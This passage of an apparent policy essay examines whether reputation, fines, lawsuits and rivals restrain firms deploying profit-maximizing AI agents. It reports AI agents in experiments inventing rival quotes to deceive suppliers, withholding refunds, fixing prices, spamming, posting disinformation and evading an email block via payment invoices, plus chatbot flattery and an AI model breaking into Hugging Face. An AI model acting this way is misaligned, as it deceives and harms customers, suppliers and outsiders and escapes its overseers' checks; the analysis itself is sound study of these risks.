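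The early leaders' success is some evidence that large leads last, but only weak evidence that the lead itself caused that success, since the same firms may have had better managers or more money. Golder and Tellis credited these firms with spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it.

*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reports that pioneers do better in markets where customers value variety and worse where customers value quality. Pioneers also have smaller market shares and fail more often where newer technology gives later entrants a large advantage. AI agents seem to be an extreme example of this. The top score on Vending-Bench 2 passed from Anthropic to OpenAI to Google during 2026, so a deployer that builds its business around one model may not stay ahead for long.

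### Turning customers into political support

A firm may be able to use politics to protect a position it can't defend in the market. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title term for a business that depends heavily on changing the law. Such a firm often starts in a legal grey area, grows until it is "too big to ban", and asks its customers to defend it. It spends early profits or investors' money on gaining users who will complain if officials try to take the service away.

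Barry and Pollman's main example is Uber, whose app let people order rides from drivers who often didn't have taxi licences. In a 2016 draft of the article, they describe how Uber lowered its prices by a quarter in two Californian cities and made up the income its drivers lost. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a limit on Uber's growth in 2015, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that predicted a 25-minute wait for a car and directed users to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

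Virginia gave way even faster. Its motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating. Uber sent its users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds of them wrote to him. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers.

Political influence can also help a firm's rivals. Virginia's temporary permit for Uber also covered its competitor Lyft, which hadn't had to win the fight itself. A more selective law can lock in a lead. New Jersey let carmakers sell directly to the public through up to four dealerships, but in practice only Tesla qualified, because the law covered only makers of zero-emission vehicles that already had a state licence before 2014.

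This strategy works best for well-funded firms with mass appeal that are fighting state or local rules, but it can fail or wear off. One group spent more than $20 million trying to legalize marijuana in Ohio and give itself the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use, and lost. Uber's victory in New York lasted three years, until the city froze most new licences for ride-hailing cars in 2018. Collier, Dubal and Carter found in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* that the politics of regulating Uber didn't fit existing models of regulation, which is a reason not to assume that AI deployers could repeat its success.

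The public sometimes gains when such a firm wins. New York's supply of taxi licences had grown only from about 12,000 to 13,000 in 75 years, and Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four years. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that this kind of lawbreaking can create openings for democratic feedback. But customers are a poor check on harm to other people. Barry and Pollman imagine a town that relaxes its limits on water pollution to please a local company, while the river carries the waste to other cities whose residents can't vote in the town. If a defector had many satisfied customers and harmed people far away, those people would likewise have no vote where its rules are set.

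### What restrained firms can copy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a general reason to think that restrained actors can keep up. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI that doesn't share human goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that would gain it about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources, such as money, that can serve many different goals.

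The name "strategy-stealing" comes from board games such as Hex. Mathematicians proved that the second player in Hex can't have a guaranteed way to win. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, because an extra move never hurts in Hex. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

Applied to firms, the argument implies that a defector gains little from reinvesting profits or collecting data, because restrained firms can do the same. Suppose nine restrained firms and one defector each have 10% of a market. If the restrained firms can match everything the defector does to grow, the defector stays at about 10%. But if the defector reaches 40% before they start copying it, matching its growth only stops it from getting further ahead.

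Restrained firms can't copy methods they have ruled out, such as inventing rival quotes. Results from Vending-Bench and from El and Zou's experiments suggest that an honest agent could copy most of what makes a maximizing agent profitable, including steady haggling and better sales pitches. A restrained firm may also choose not to keep up, for instance because its owner is happy with $500 a week.

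Christiano saw a similar weakness in his own argument. In the discussion below the essay, he worried that people might not understand or care about the long-term future, and that AI would give them new ways to damage it. In particular, they might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He added that even if researchers learn how to make AI systems share human goals, many people may not try to use that knowledge. The essay had argued that people who care little for the long term would hold a smaller share of future influence. This might give an AI with other goals a one-time advantage, but everyone else could still match its strategies.

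Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, argued that an agent that respects its user's wishes will do so even when the user is mistaken, and that a user who can't understand a subtle strategy can't copy it. A shop owner who insists on understanding every decision may therefore lose to a defector who doesn't.

Christiano replied that the user needn't ask for anything as specific as starting a car company. The user could tell the agent to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. The agent could then use strategies the user would never have thought of. Dai objected that Christiano seemed to rely on narrow instructions when arguing that such agents are safe and on broad ones when arguing that they can compete. Christiano disagreed, saying he meant what the user would want on reflection. In practice, a shop owner who tells an agent to "make me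 money and keep me in control" limits what it may do to the owner, but not how much profit it may pursue or what it may do to the neighbours.

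## Do customers and investors punish firms that defect?

Customers and investors can punish a firm severely when they learn that it has cheated them, but they do little when it has harmed somebody else. A company that falsifies its accounts typically loses far more in market value than it does in legal penalties, while the loss for breaking environmental laws is roughly equal to the penalties. If AI deployers face the same treatment, a defector may soon regret deploying agents that cheat customers, but it has little to fear from the market if its agents harm third parties.

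Users sometimes prefer the more harmful version of an AI product. In one case, customers pressed a company to bring back a model known for flattery.

### Measuring a lost reputation

Economists measure a firm's reputational loss by looking at how far its market value falls when investors learn of its misconduct. They then subtract everything they can explain in other ways:

reputational loss = fall in market value − legal penalties − correction of false accounts

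The remainder is an estimate of the future profit that the firm will lose as customers leave and lenders and suppliers demand better terms.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) illustrates the correction with a firm that has $100 of assets and a market value of $150. Its managers invent another $10 of assets, and investors, who value such firms at 1.5 times their assets, push its value up to $165. When the truth comes out, the value should fall by $15 even if everyone forgives the managers. If it falls by $45 and investors expect $5 in fines, the remaining $25 is the reputational loss.

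They applied this method to US enforcement actions against 585 firms for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. The 384 firms with enough data lost 38% of their value on average, or $152.5 billion in total. Legal penalties accounted for $13.6 billion of this and the correction of the accounts for $37.4 billion. That left about $101.5 billion, two-thirds of the total, as lost reputation. For each dollar of inflated value, a firm lost that dollar plus another $3.08, of which $2.71 was reputational.

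The reputational figure is a remainder, so it includes costs that have little to do with trust, such as the time managers spend on an investigation. It also covers only firms that regulators caught. Suppose a firm keeps the whole extra dollar if it goes undetected and loses $3.08 if it is caught. Cheating then pays on average when the chance of detection is below 1/4.08, or about 25%. As a very rough guide to that chance, Karpoff and colleagues divided the number of enforcement actions by the number of firms that had corrected their accounts, and got 40%. The true figure could be much lower, since firms that cheat undetected have no reason to correct their accounts.

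### When the victims are outsiders

The result for pollution is very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that firms lost market value after breaking environmental laws, but only about as much as their legal penalties. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova. It measured share prices over two days around the first press report and compared the losses with the fines in the 148 cases where fines could be documented. Investors seem to have reacted mainly to the penalties they expected the firms to pay.

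*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. In more recent cases, share prices fell by less, and the average reputational loss was again too small to distinguish from zero.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) compared both kinds of victim in a single study of British firms, *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. In the US, news of misconduct often leaks out over several years, but British regulators at the time usually announced a case only once, after settling the penalty, and shareholders almost never sued. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and its legal cost together.

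Armour and colleagues kept 40 of 341 announcements from 2001 to 2011. They removed those about individuals or unlisted companies, those where the news had leaked early, and those that coincided with other news about the firm or left the cost unclear.

| Victims | Cases | Typical misconduct | Change in share price over three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | Mis-sold products, misleading advertisements, late announcements to shareholders | −2.62% |
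| Third parties | 14 | Weak checks on money laundering, market manipulation, unreported trades | +0.24% |

The small rise for third-party cases could easily be chance. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fines.

The third-party result is weak evidence on its own. With only 14 cases, the data are also consistent with a fall of almost 2%, and half of the cases were failures to report trades, which are unlikely to cause much outrage. The environmental studies, which cover more obvious harm, support the same conclusion. Armour and colleagues also mention a large study of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses than earlier work, perhaps because it included milder cases. So the reputational loss from cheating customers may often be smaller than these figures suggest.

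In an article for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues argued that regulators should impose much larger penalties for third-party harm because the market doesn't punish it. Those penalties would help only if they arrived before the defector had secured its gains.

### Which misdeeds of AI agents would customers punish?

AI agents in the experiments by Andon Labs, Bottleneck Labs, and El and Zou did several things that a real market might punish. The table sorts these actions by who bears the harm.

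| Misdeed | Who bears it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing valid refunds | Customers | Notice at once and shop elsewhere |
| Misrepresenting products | Customers | Stop buying, if they discover the claim was false |
| Fixing prices with rivals | Customers | Very little if every nearby seller has joined |
| Inventing rival quotes | Suppliers | Refuse to deal, if they ever find out |
| Sending spam and unordered invoices | Strangers | Complain, but they have no business to withdraw |
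| Posting disinformation | The public | Very little, since few can trace it to a firm |

Reputation should work best against refused refunds, because the victims immediately know what happened and whom to blame. Withholding refunds saved Opus 5 about 1.5% of its final balance in Vending-Bench Arena. In a real market, a shop would lose that whole advantage if angry customers cost it 2% of its profit.

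Lying to suppliers is more profitable and harder to detect. Opus 5.5 used an invented quote to get 26% off the price of a soda, and the supplier could have discovered the lie only by finding out what a competitor charged. Fear of a bad reputation may therefore be least effective at preventing the most profitable kind of cheating.

Disinformation and fake reviews make public information less reliable. If a shop's agent posts fake reviews, shoppers may stop trusting all reviews, including an honest competitor's genuine ones. Both shops then lose, but the defector may keep its advantage over the honest shop.

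People who aren't a defector's customers have some power over it when it depends on a company that will act on their behalf. When Bottleneck Labs' agents sent spam to such people, the email services began to limit the agents' accounts. A payments company or an app store could do the same.

Customers also have to know which firms to avoid. They can't see an agent's instructions, so after a scandal they may avoid all AI-run shops. This lowers the restrained shops' profits along with the defector's, so D(x) may not fall. A restrained shop gains from a rival's bad reputation only if it can convince customers it is different, for example with a refund guarantee they can enforce.

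### Users who prefer the harmful version

Customers resent a firm that cheats them out of a refund, but they may become loyal to one whose chatbot flatters them. In a fuller version of their work on sycophantic chatbots, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, across 11 AI models. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

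Besides the live chat in which 800 people discussed a real conflict, they ran two experiments in which participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read one reply. All 2,405 participants were in the US. These are the differences between people who got a sycophantic reply and people who got a critical one:

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
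|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet people in the live chat said they were 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic model with similar questions, and the first experiment had the same result. People trusted a reply less when they were told an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

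The 13% figure probably overstates what a company would gain from flattery. In the live chat, the researchers instructed the critical model to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" and included no neutral model for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer approval to condemnation. A chatbot that criticizes users only when they deserve it would presumably drive fewer away.

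Still, OpenAI's customers behaved much as one would expect from the experiments. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that after users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, Sam Altman announced that paying users would get GPT-4o back. In October 2025 he promised a new version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analysed posts from Keep4o, the campaign to keep GPT-4o. One option its supporters discussed was moving to other companies' models. They valued GPT-4o's capabilities as well as its manner, so they weren't only asking for flattery. Still, some of OpenAI's keenest customers threatened to leave after it made its product less validating, which works against a norm of restraint. Some customers in other markets also look for lenient suppliers, such as car owners who want an easy emissions test.

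Users had complained about excessive flattery a few months earlier, when OpenAI withdrew its April update. The two reactions are compatible if people dislike flattery when they recognize it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair", and an earlier version of the paper suggested that preferences might change once people could see the sycophancy. If that is right, customer backlash would remove the most obvious flattery, but a firm that deploys maximizing agents could still use subtler kinds.

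### The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

The best-documented case of users leaving an AI company over its conduct began in late February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI then replaced it on a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). One company kept a limit and lost business to a rival, although the dispute wasn't about maximizing agents.

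*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US users removed the ChatGPT app on Saturday, February 28, at almost four times the previous day's rate. One-star reviews rose by 775%, and Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store. However, few people remove the app on a normal day, so even after this increase, ChatGPT's daily US users were only 2% below the previous week. US visits to its website fell by 17%, but Lee seems to have compared a Sunday with a Monday, so some of that may be the usual weekend dip.

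The QuitGPT campaign mobilized more than 1.5 million people, according to the OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users that month, The American Bazaar reported, so even if every supporter had left, OpenAI would have lost about one user in 600.

Most of the lost revenue would have come from paying users. If each paid $20 a month, about 830,000 of them would have had to leave for a year to cost OpenAI $200 million. That is more than half of the campaign's supporters, many of whom had probably never paid. The contract may well have been worth more to OpenAI than the customers it lost.

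The rush to leave ChatGPT faded within weeks, but Claude kept most of its gains. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that ChatGPT removals peaked at about three times the average in the week of March 9 to 15. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from March 1 to 5. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that Claude's share of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March. By June, Claude's daily US users were up 1,100% since January, while ChatGPT's were down 12%. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) cited card data showing that Claude's paying US customers grew by about 75% between January and mid-May and kept growing after the March spike.

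The dispute can't explain all of this. ChatGPT's share had already been falling for months, and Claude had been climbing the App Store since January. A recent Claude feature also made switching easier by letting people import another chatbot's memory of them. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that some of those who left also objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Donald Trump.

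Many people also added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. In May, 65.8% of Claude's mobile users in the US also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January, and Apptopia concluded that Claude wasn't taking ChatGPT's mobile customers.

Even a small boycott can greatly help a restrained rival. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If 2% of ChatGPT's users switched to Claude, the loss would barely affect OpenAI, but Claude's audience would more than double. A boycott of a large defector may therefore reduce the net advantage of defecting less by lowering M(x) than by raising R(x). This effect could grow as defection spreads, because fewer restrained firms would share the customers who object. It depends on those firms being good enough, and well enough known, for people to switch.

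The episode is a partial exception to the rule that customers ignore harm to third parties. Most people whom autonomous weapons might kill don't subscribe to ChatGPT, but American users could easily imagine themselves under mass surveillance, so some may have been protecting their own interests.

### Worried people who keep using AI

Opinion polls suggest that many more people might join a boycott. In one, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026).

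Usage has kept growing anyway. ChatGPT went from 900 million weekly users in February to 1.2 billion by late September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Those are worldwide figures, while the polls cover only the US, but chatbot apps' share of the time that Americans spend on mobile apps also roughly doubled in the year to May 2026, Apptopia found. (That share did fall by about 8% from April to May.)

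Some of the worried people may not use AI. Apptopia estimated that 43% of US mobile phone users had never tried a chatbot app. If the same percentage applies to all adults, at least 30% of Americans have used one and also worry that AI could threaten human survival.

That is not irrational, since someone who gives up a useful chatbot loses its benefits and has almost no effect on how fast AI develops. The polls also measured worry about AI in general, which gives people no reason to leave one company for another. A worried person may find it easier to vote for stricter rules, which would bind every company at once without requiring anyone to give up their chatbot first.

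## Do fines and lawsuits arrive in time to matter?

Fines and lawsuits usually arrive years after a profitable practice begins. A late penalty can still deter a firm, but it has to be much larger than an early one, and some firms could never pay it. In several well-known European cases, regulators took six to 20 years to impose a fine. Governments had only begun to act against AI companies by the end of 2026. An email service or a payment company, by contrast, can cut off a misbehaving agent within days.

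### How large a late fine has to be

Suppose a practice earns a defector g a year until a regulator stops it after T years. The defector then has to pay a fine F with probability q. If the defector discounts future money at a rate r, the practice pays when

g(1 − e^(−rT))/r > qFe^(−rT)

The left side is today's value of the gains and the right side is today's value of the expected fine. The smallest fine that deters is therefore

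F = g(e^(rT) − 1)/(rq)

The table uses g = $100 million, r = 10% and q = 0.5. In the last column, the yearly gain starts at $100 million and grows at 20% a year, compounded continuously like the discount rate.

| Penalty delay | Fine needed, steady gains | Fine needed, growing gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $210 million | $232 million |
| 3 years | $700 million | $945 million |
| 6 years | $1.64 billion | $3.0 billion |
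| 10 years | $3.4 billion | $9.3 billion |

Most of the increase comes from the extra years of profit. With steady gains, a six-year delay would require a fine of $1.2 billion even if the defector didn't discount the future. The other $440 million makes up for the late payment. If a court stopped the practice after one year, a fine of $347 million would be enough, even if the court didn't impose it until the sixth year.

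Compounding makes delay more costly because the last years before the penalty are the most profitable. The defector may also keep part of its lead after it stops, for example because customers stay out of habit. If that remaining lead is worth $20 million a year forever, the fine has to rise by another $400 million.

### Why a bigger fine may not help

In principle, a government can make up for any delay with a bigger fine. The economist Gary Becker made the classic argument of this kind in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He assumed that offenders weigh their expected gains against their expected losses, so a rarely imposed fine can deter as well as a common one if it is proportionately larger. Because catching offenders costs much more than collecting fines, a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more.

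In the example, if the chance of a fine falls from 50% to 5%, the fine needed after six years rises from $1.64 billion to $16.4 billion. Few firms have that much money. Very large fines also remove the reason to avoid worse offences, as the economist George Stigler pointed out in 1970. If the fine for withholding refunds would already ruin a shop, a further fine won't deter it from dumping its waste in the street.

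*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the legal scholar Steven Shavell, examines firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so it treats any larger penalty as if it equalled its assets and takes too little care. It also has less reason to buy insurance, since its victims would bear any losses beyond its assets.

With $500 million in assets, the defector in the example won't be deterred by any fine, however large, if the delay is longer than about 2.2 years. The owners can lower that limit by taking the profits out each year, as the profit-maximizing owners in Dutta and Radner's model do. Limited liability generally protects money that shareholders have already received, although courts can sometimes recover payments a firm made to avoid its creditors.

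This problem is worst for small deployers. A large AI company can pay a billion-dollar fine, but the managers who chose the practice may have left by then. If 15% of managers leave each year, only 38% will still be there after six years. A manager who expects to leave may reasonably consider the bonuses and ignore the fine.

### How long penalties have taken

The European Commission's decisions give the start of each offence and the date of the fine. The table also includes Volkswagen's first large settlement in the US, over diesel cars that it had programmed to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them.

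| Case | Practice began | First large penalty | Delay | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, rebates that shut out a rival | 2002 | May 2009 | 6.6 years | €1.06 billion |
| Google, terms for Android phone makers | 2011 | July 2018 | 7.5 years | €4.34 billion |
| Volkswagen, US diesel cars | 2008 | June 2016 | About 8 years | Up to $14.7 billion |
| Google, favouring its own shopping service | 2008 | June 2017 | 9.5 years | €2.42 billion |
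| European truck makers, price fixing | 1997 | July 2016 | 19.5 years | €2.93 billion |

These are famous cases, and ordinary ones may well be faster. The SEC fined Knight Capital 14 months after its trading failure, which had happened in public and left little to investigate. But courts can reduce or cancel a fine on appeal. One cancelled Intel's fine in 2022, and the Commission replaced it the next year with one of €376 million.

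Profits are harder to establish than fines, but German prosecutors estimated Volkswagen's. In June 2018, they ordered the company to pay €1 billion, made up of a €5 million fine and €995 million to take away what it had gained. Spread evenly over eight years, that gain is about €124 million a year. At a 10% discount rate, a guaranteed penalty of about €1.5 billion at the end of the eight years would have cancelled it out.

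The scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, about 20 times the gain prosecutors estimated. Even with an eight-year delay, cheating was a bad bet for the company if the chance of getting caught was more than about 5%. That threshold would be higher if prosecutors underestimated the gain, as they may have. The size of the penalty therefore wasn't the main problem. Volkswagen's managers may have thought the risk was tiny, or that somebody else would pay. Its former chief executive, who denied wrongdoing, agreed in 2021 to pay the company €11.2 million, less than 0.04% of what the scandal cost it.

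### Lawsuits against AI companies

The largest early penalty for an AI company was the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Anthropic began downloading the books in 2021, and a group of authors sued in August 2024. The suit took only 13 months, but the settlement came more than four years after the downloading began. Three days before the settlement, Anthropic had announced an investment that valued it at $183 billion, more than 100 times the payment. The books were only one of many things that made Anthropic valuable, but the comparison shows how small a late penalty can look to a firm that has grown quickly.

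A similar case against OpenAI has taken longer. The Authors Guild and the New York Times sued in late 2023. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), in November 2026 the judge was only about to consider whether training AI models on copyrighted work is "fair use", which US law allows without permission. By then, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law, and this uncertainty lowers q as well as lengthening T.

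State governments have begun suing more recently. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, in a complaint that treats ChatGPT as a defective product and names Sam Altman personally (The Next Web, 2026). On October 14, the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also cite some OpenAI models' flattery as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent.

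OpenAI had withdrawn its most flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, about 18 months before these suits. The states responded much faster to problems with OpenAI's agents. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how 15 states demanded answers from the company. The October suits cite the incident, and Iowa's includes a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Customers and investors seldom punish a company for harming third parties, so the suits may provide some of the missing punishment.

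OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). All the incidents in the suits may date from before August, when the company launched a version for teenagers. The states doubt that this version is any safer, but the timing illustrates how a court hearing a late lawsuit may be judging a product the firm has already replaced.

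Private suits add to the pressure on OpenAI, which faced dozens of individual suits by June, according to The Next Web. Four more people sued on the same day as the eight states, a day after a proposed class action over children's data was filed. Many of the private cases are now part of a single proceeding in California, while the state claims are set to run in parallel in nine state courts. This gives the states nine chances to win, which raises q, but appeals in any of these courts could delay payment.

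Scripps News reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) that the eight states want court-ordered safeguards as well as money. Safeguards could matter more because they would end the practice instead of penalizing it afterwards. The states also had a recent success against Meta, which agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media.

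### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit. The main reasons it gave were that technical standards weren't ready and that countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would check compliance.

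| Rules | Apply from | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, including some harmful manipulation | February 2, 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| New bans on sexual images of real people without consent and on child abuse images | December 2, 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 (fines possible a year later) | €15 million or 3% |
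| High-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027, postponed from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028, postponed from August 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

*Chapter XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the 7% limit, and *Article 101* (European Commission) sets out the limit for model developers. Delay makes these fines much weaker deterrents. A retailer with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion faces a maximum fine of €30 million for most offences. With the same discount rate and odds as before, that fine deters a practice earning up to about €14 million a year if it comes after one year, but only a practice earning less than €1.8 million a year if it comes after six. For a banned practice, the corresponding earnings are about €33 million and €4.3 million a year.

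Fines for small firms are capped at the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. A firm with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €30,000 for most offences. It could probably survive that fine, but it might also treat it as a cost of doing business.

The postponement also rewards early deployment. A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the new rules apply can stay there without meeting them, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. A European shop agent that hired its own staff, as Luna did, would probably count as high-risk, and its deployer could avoid the new duties by starting before December 2027. This exemption may not last long, because the deployer would have to forgo major redesigns while its rivals improved their agents.

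The same regulation shows that lawmakers can also move quickly. In January 2026, the European Commission began investigating the social network X after sexual images of real people made with its Grok tool spread on the site, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The new bans took effect 11 months later. The delay was much shorter than in the competition cases, but the harm was obvious and few politicians would have defended it. Subtle harms, such as flattery that makes people less willing to apologize, would probably take longer to address.

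Daily penalties are the Act's best protection against delay. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*, the Commission's AI Office can charge a firm up to 5% of its average daily turnover for every day that it fails to comply with an order. At the maximum rate, the retailer with €1 billion in annual turnover would pay about €137,000 a day, or €50 million a year, and would lose money on any practice that earned less. Nor can a firm run out the five-year time limit for penalties by continuing the offence, because the limit starts only when the offence ends.

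However, these payments start only after the office makes a demand or a decision, and they don't apply to every deployer. The office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems inside very large platforms and search engines. A retailer that rented another company's model would usually answer to a national authority instead.

Enforcement has so far consisted mostly of requests for information. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, and can then demand access to a model, impose fines or have the model withdrawn. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers.

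*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also describes an open letter urging the Commission to go further, up to removing models from the market and imposing fines. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

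### Penalties from private companies

A private company can act without proving a case in court. Email services began to limit Bottleneck Labs' agents during the agents' 72-hour test. Payment companies have moved almost as fast against much larger businesses. On December 4, 2020, the New York Times published an article about videos of rape and child abuse on Pornhub. Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments there six days later, and Pornhub removed most of its videos within days. This helped victims who were mostly third parties, but the site had existed since 2007, so the card companies acted quickly only once the harm had embarrassed them.

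Insurers can put pressure on deployers before any harm occurs by refusing to cover it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Without cover, a deployer with assets to lose has more reason to restrain its agents. The exclusion does little to deter a deployer with few assets, and it leaves that deployer's victims with nobody who can pay.

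Private penalties have other weaknesses. The company imposing them is protecting its own business, so it may be reluctant to drop a very profitable customer. An agent may also get around a block, as one of Bottleneck Labs' agents did with its Stripe invoices. A company that acts within hours will sometimes cut off an honest shop by mistake, which makes restraint less profitable too.

### Ways to shorten the delay

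Interim orders stop a practice while the authorities are still deciding whether it is illegal. In the earlier example, stopping the practice after one year instead of six cut the necessary fine from $1.64 billion to $347 million. The European Commission issued such an order against the chipmaker Broadcom in October 2019, less than four months after opening its investigation. It was the Commission's first interim order in 18 years. They are rare partly because the Commission has to show a risk of serious and irreparable damage.

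National authorities can do the same for AI. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, about two months after Meta announced them. But if an authority stops something harmless, the firm can lose sales it can't get back.

A bond addresses the risk that a firm might not be able to pay a fine. The deployer deposits money before it deploys the agent and gets it back with interest if nothing goes wrong, much as US coal companies must guarantee the cost of restoring land before they mine it. In the six-year example, a bond of about $900 million would deter as well as the $1.64 billion fine, assuming it earns 10% interest. Few new firms could raise that much, so large bonds would also protect established firms from competition. Such bonds make most sense where a single failure could do enormous damage to outsiders,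 such as when an agent controls a power grid.

Deferring pay addresses the problem of managers who leave before a fine arrives, and bank regulators adopted it after 2008. Suppose a manager earns an extra $1 million a year from the practice for six years, and the firm holds the money until it knows whether it will be fined. If the chance of a fine is 50%, the manager still expects to keep $3 million, so holding back the bonus alone doesn't deter the practice. The firm would also have to hold back at least $6 million of pay the manager would have earned anyway. That might work at a large company, but the manager of a small shop is often its owner, who could take the money out as profit.

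## When do rivals have to follow?

A restrained firm has to follow a defector once it can no longer cover its costs any other way. Many firms will follow sooner, because the defector earns more or because they fear the consequences of waiting. In the market that provides the best field evidence, strict firms stayed in business even though customers could easily leave for a more lenient rival. AI companies have said they might relax their safeguards if rivals do, but they are racing to build models, which differs from deploying maximizing agents.

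Rivals can have reason to follow long before they have to. In the invented market where defection spreads to every shop, defecting is profitable from the start, but a restrained shop still earns $370 a week when half the shops have defected and $290 when three-quarters have. If its owner needs $350 a week to live on, the shop can hold out until about 56% of shops have defected. An owner with savings can hold out longer.

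### Three reasons to copy

A firm may copy a defector because its customers are leaving, its investors compare the two firms' results, or it fears falling behind.

| Reason to copy | Evidence for it | Firms that wouldn't copy |
|---|---|---|
| Customers are leaving | Sales fall after a defector opens nearby | Those whose customers can't leave |
| Investors compare results | Funding or the share price falls while sales hold up | Those that need no outside money |
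| Fear of falling behind | The firm copies before it loses sales or funding | Those that could easily catch up later |

The last column is the most useful, since two firms may act alike because each found the same profitable tactic. If firms that don't face a pressure copy their rivals as often as firms that do, the pressure probably isn't causing the copying.

### When customers leave

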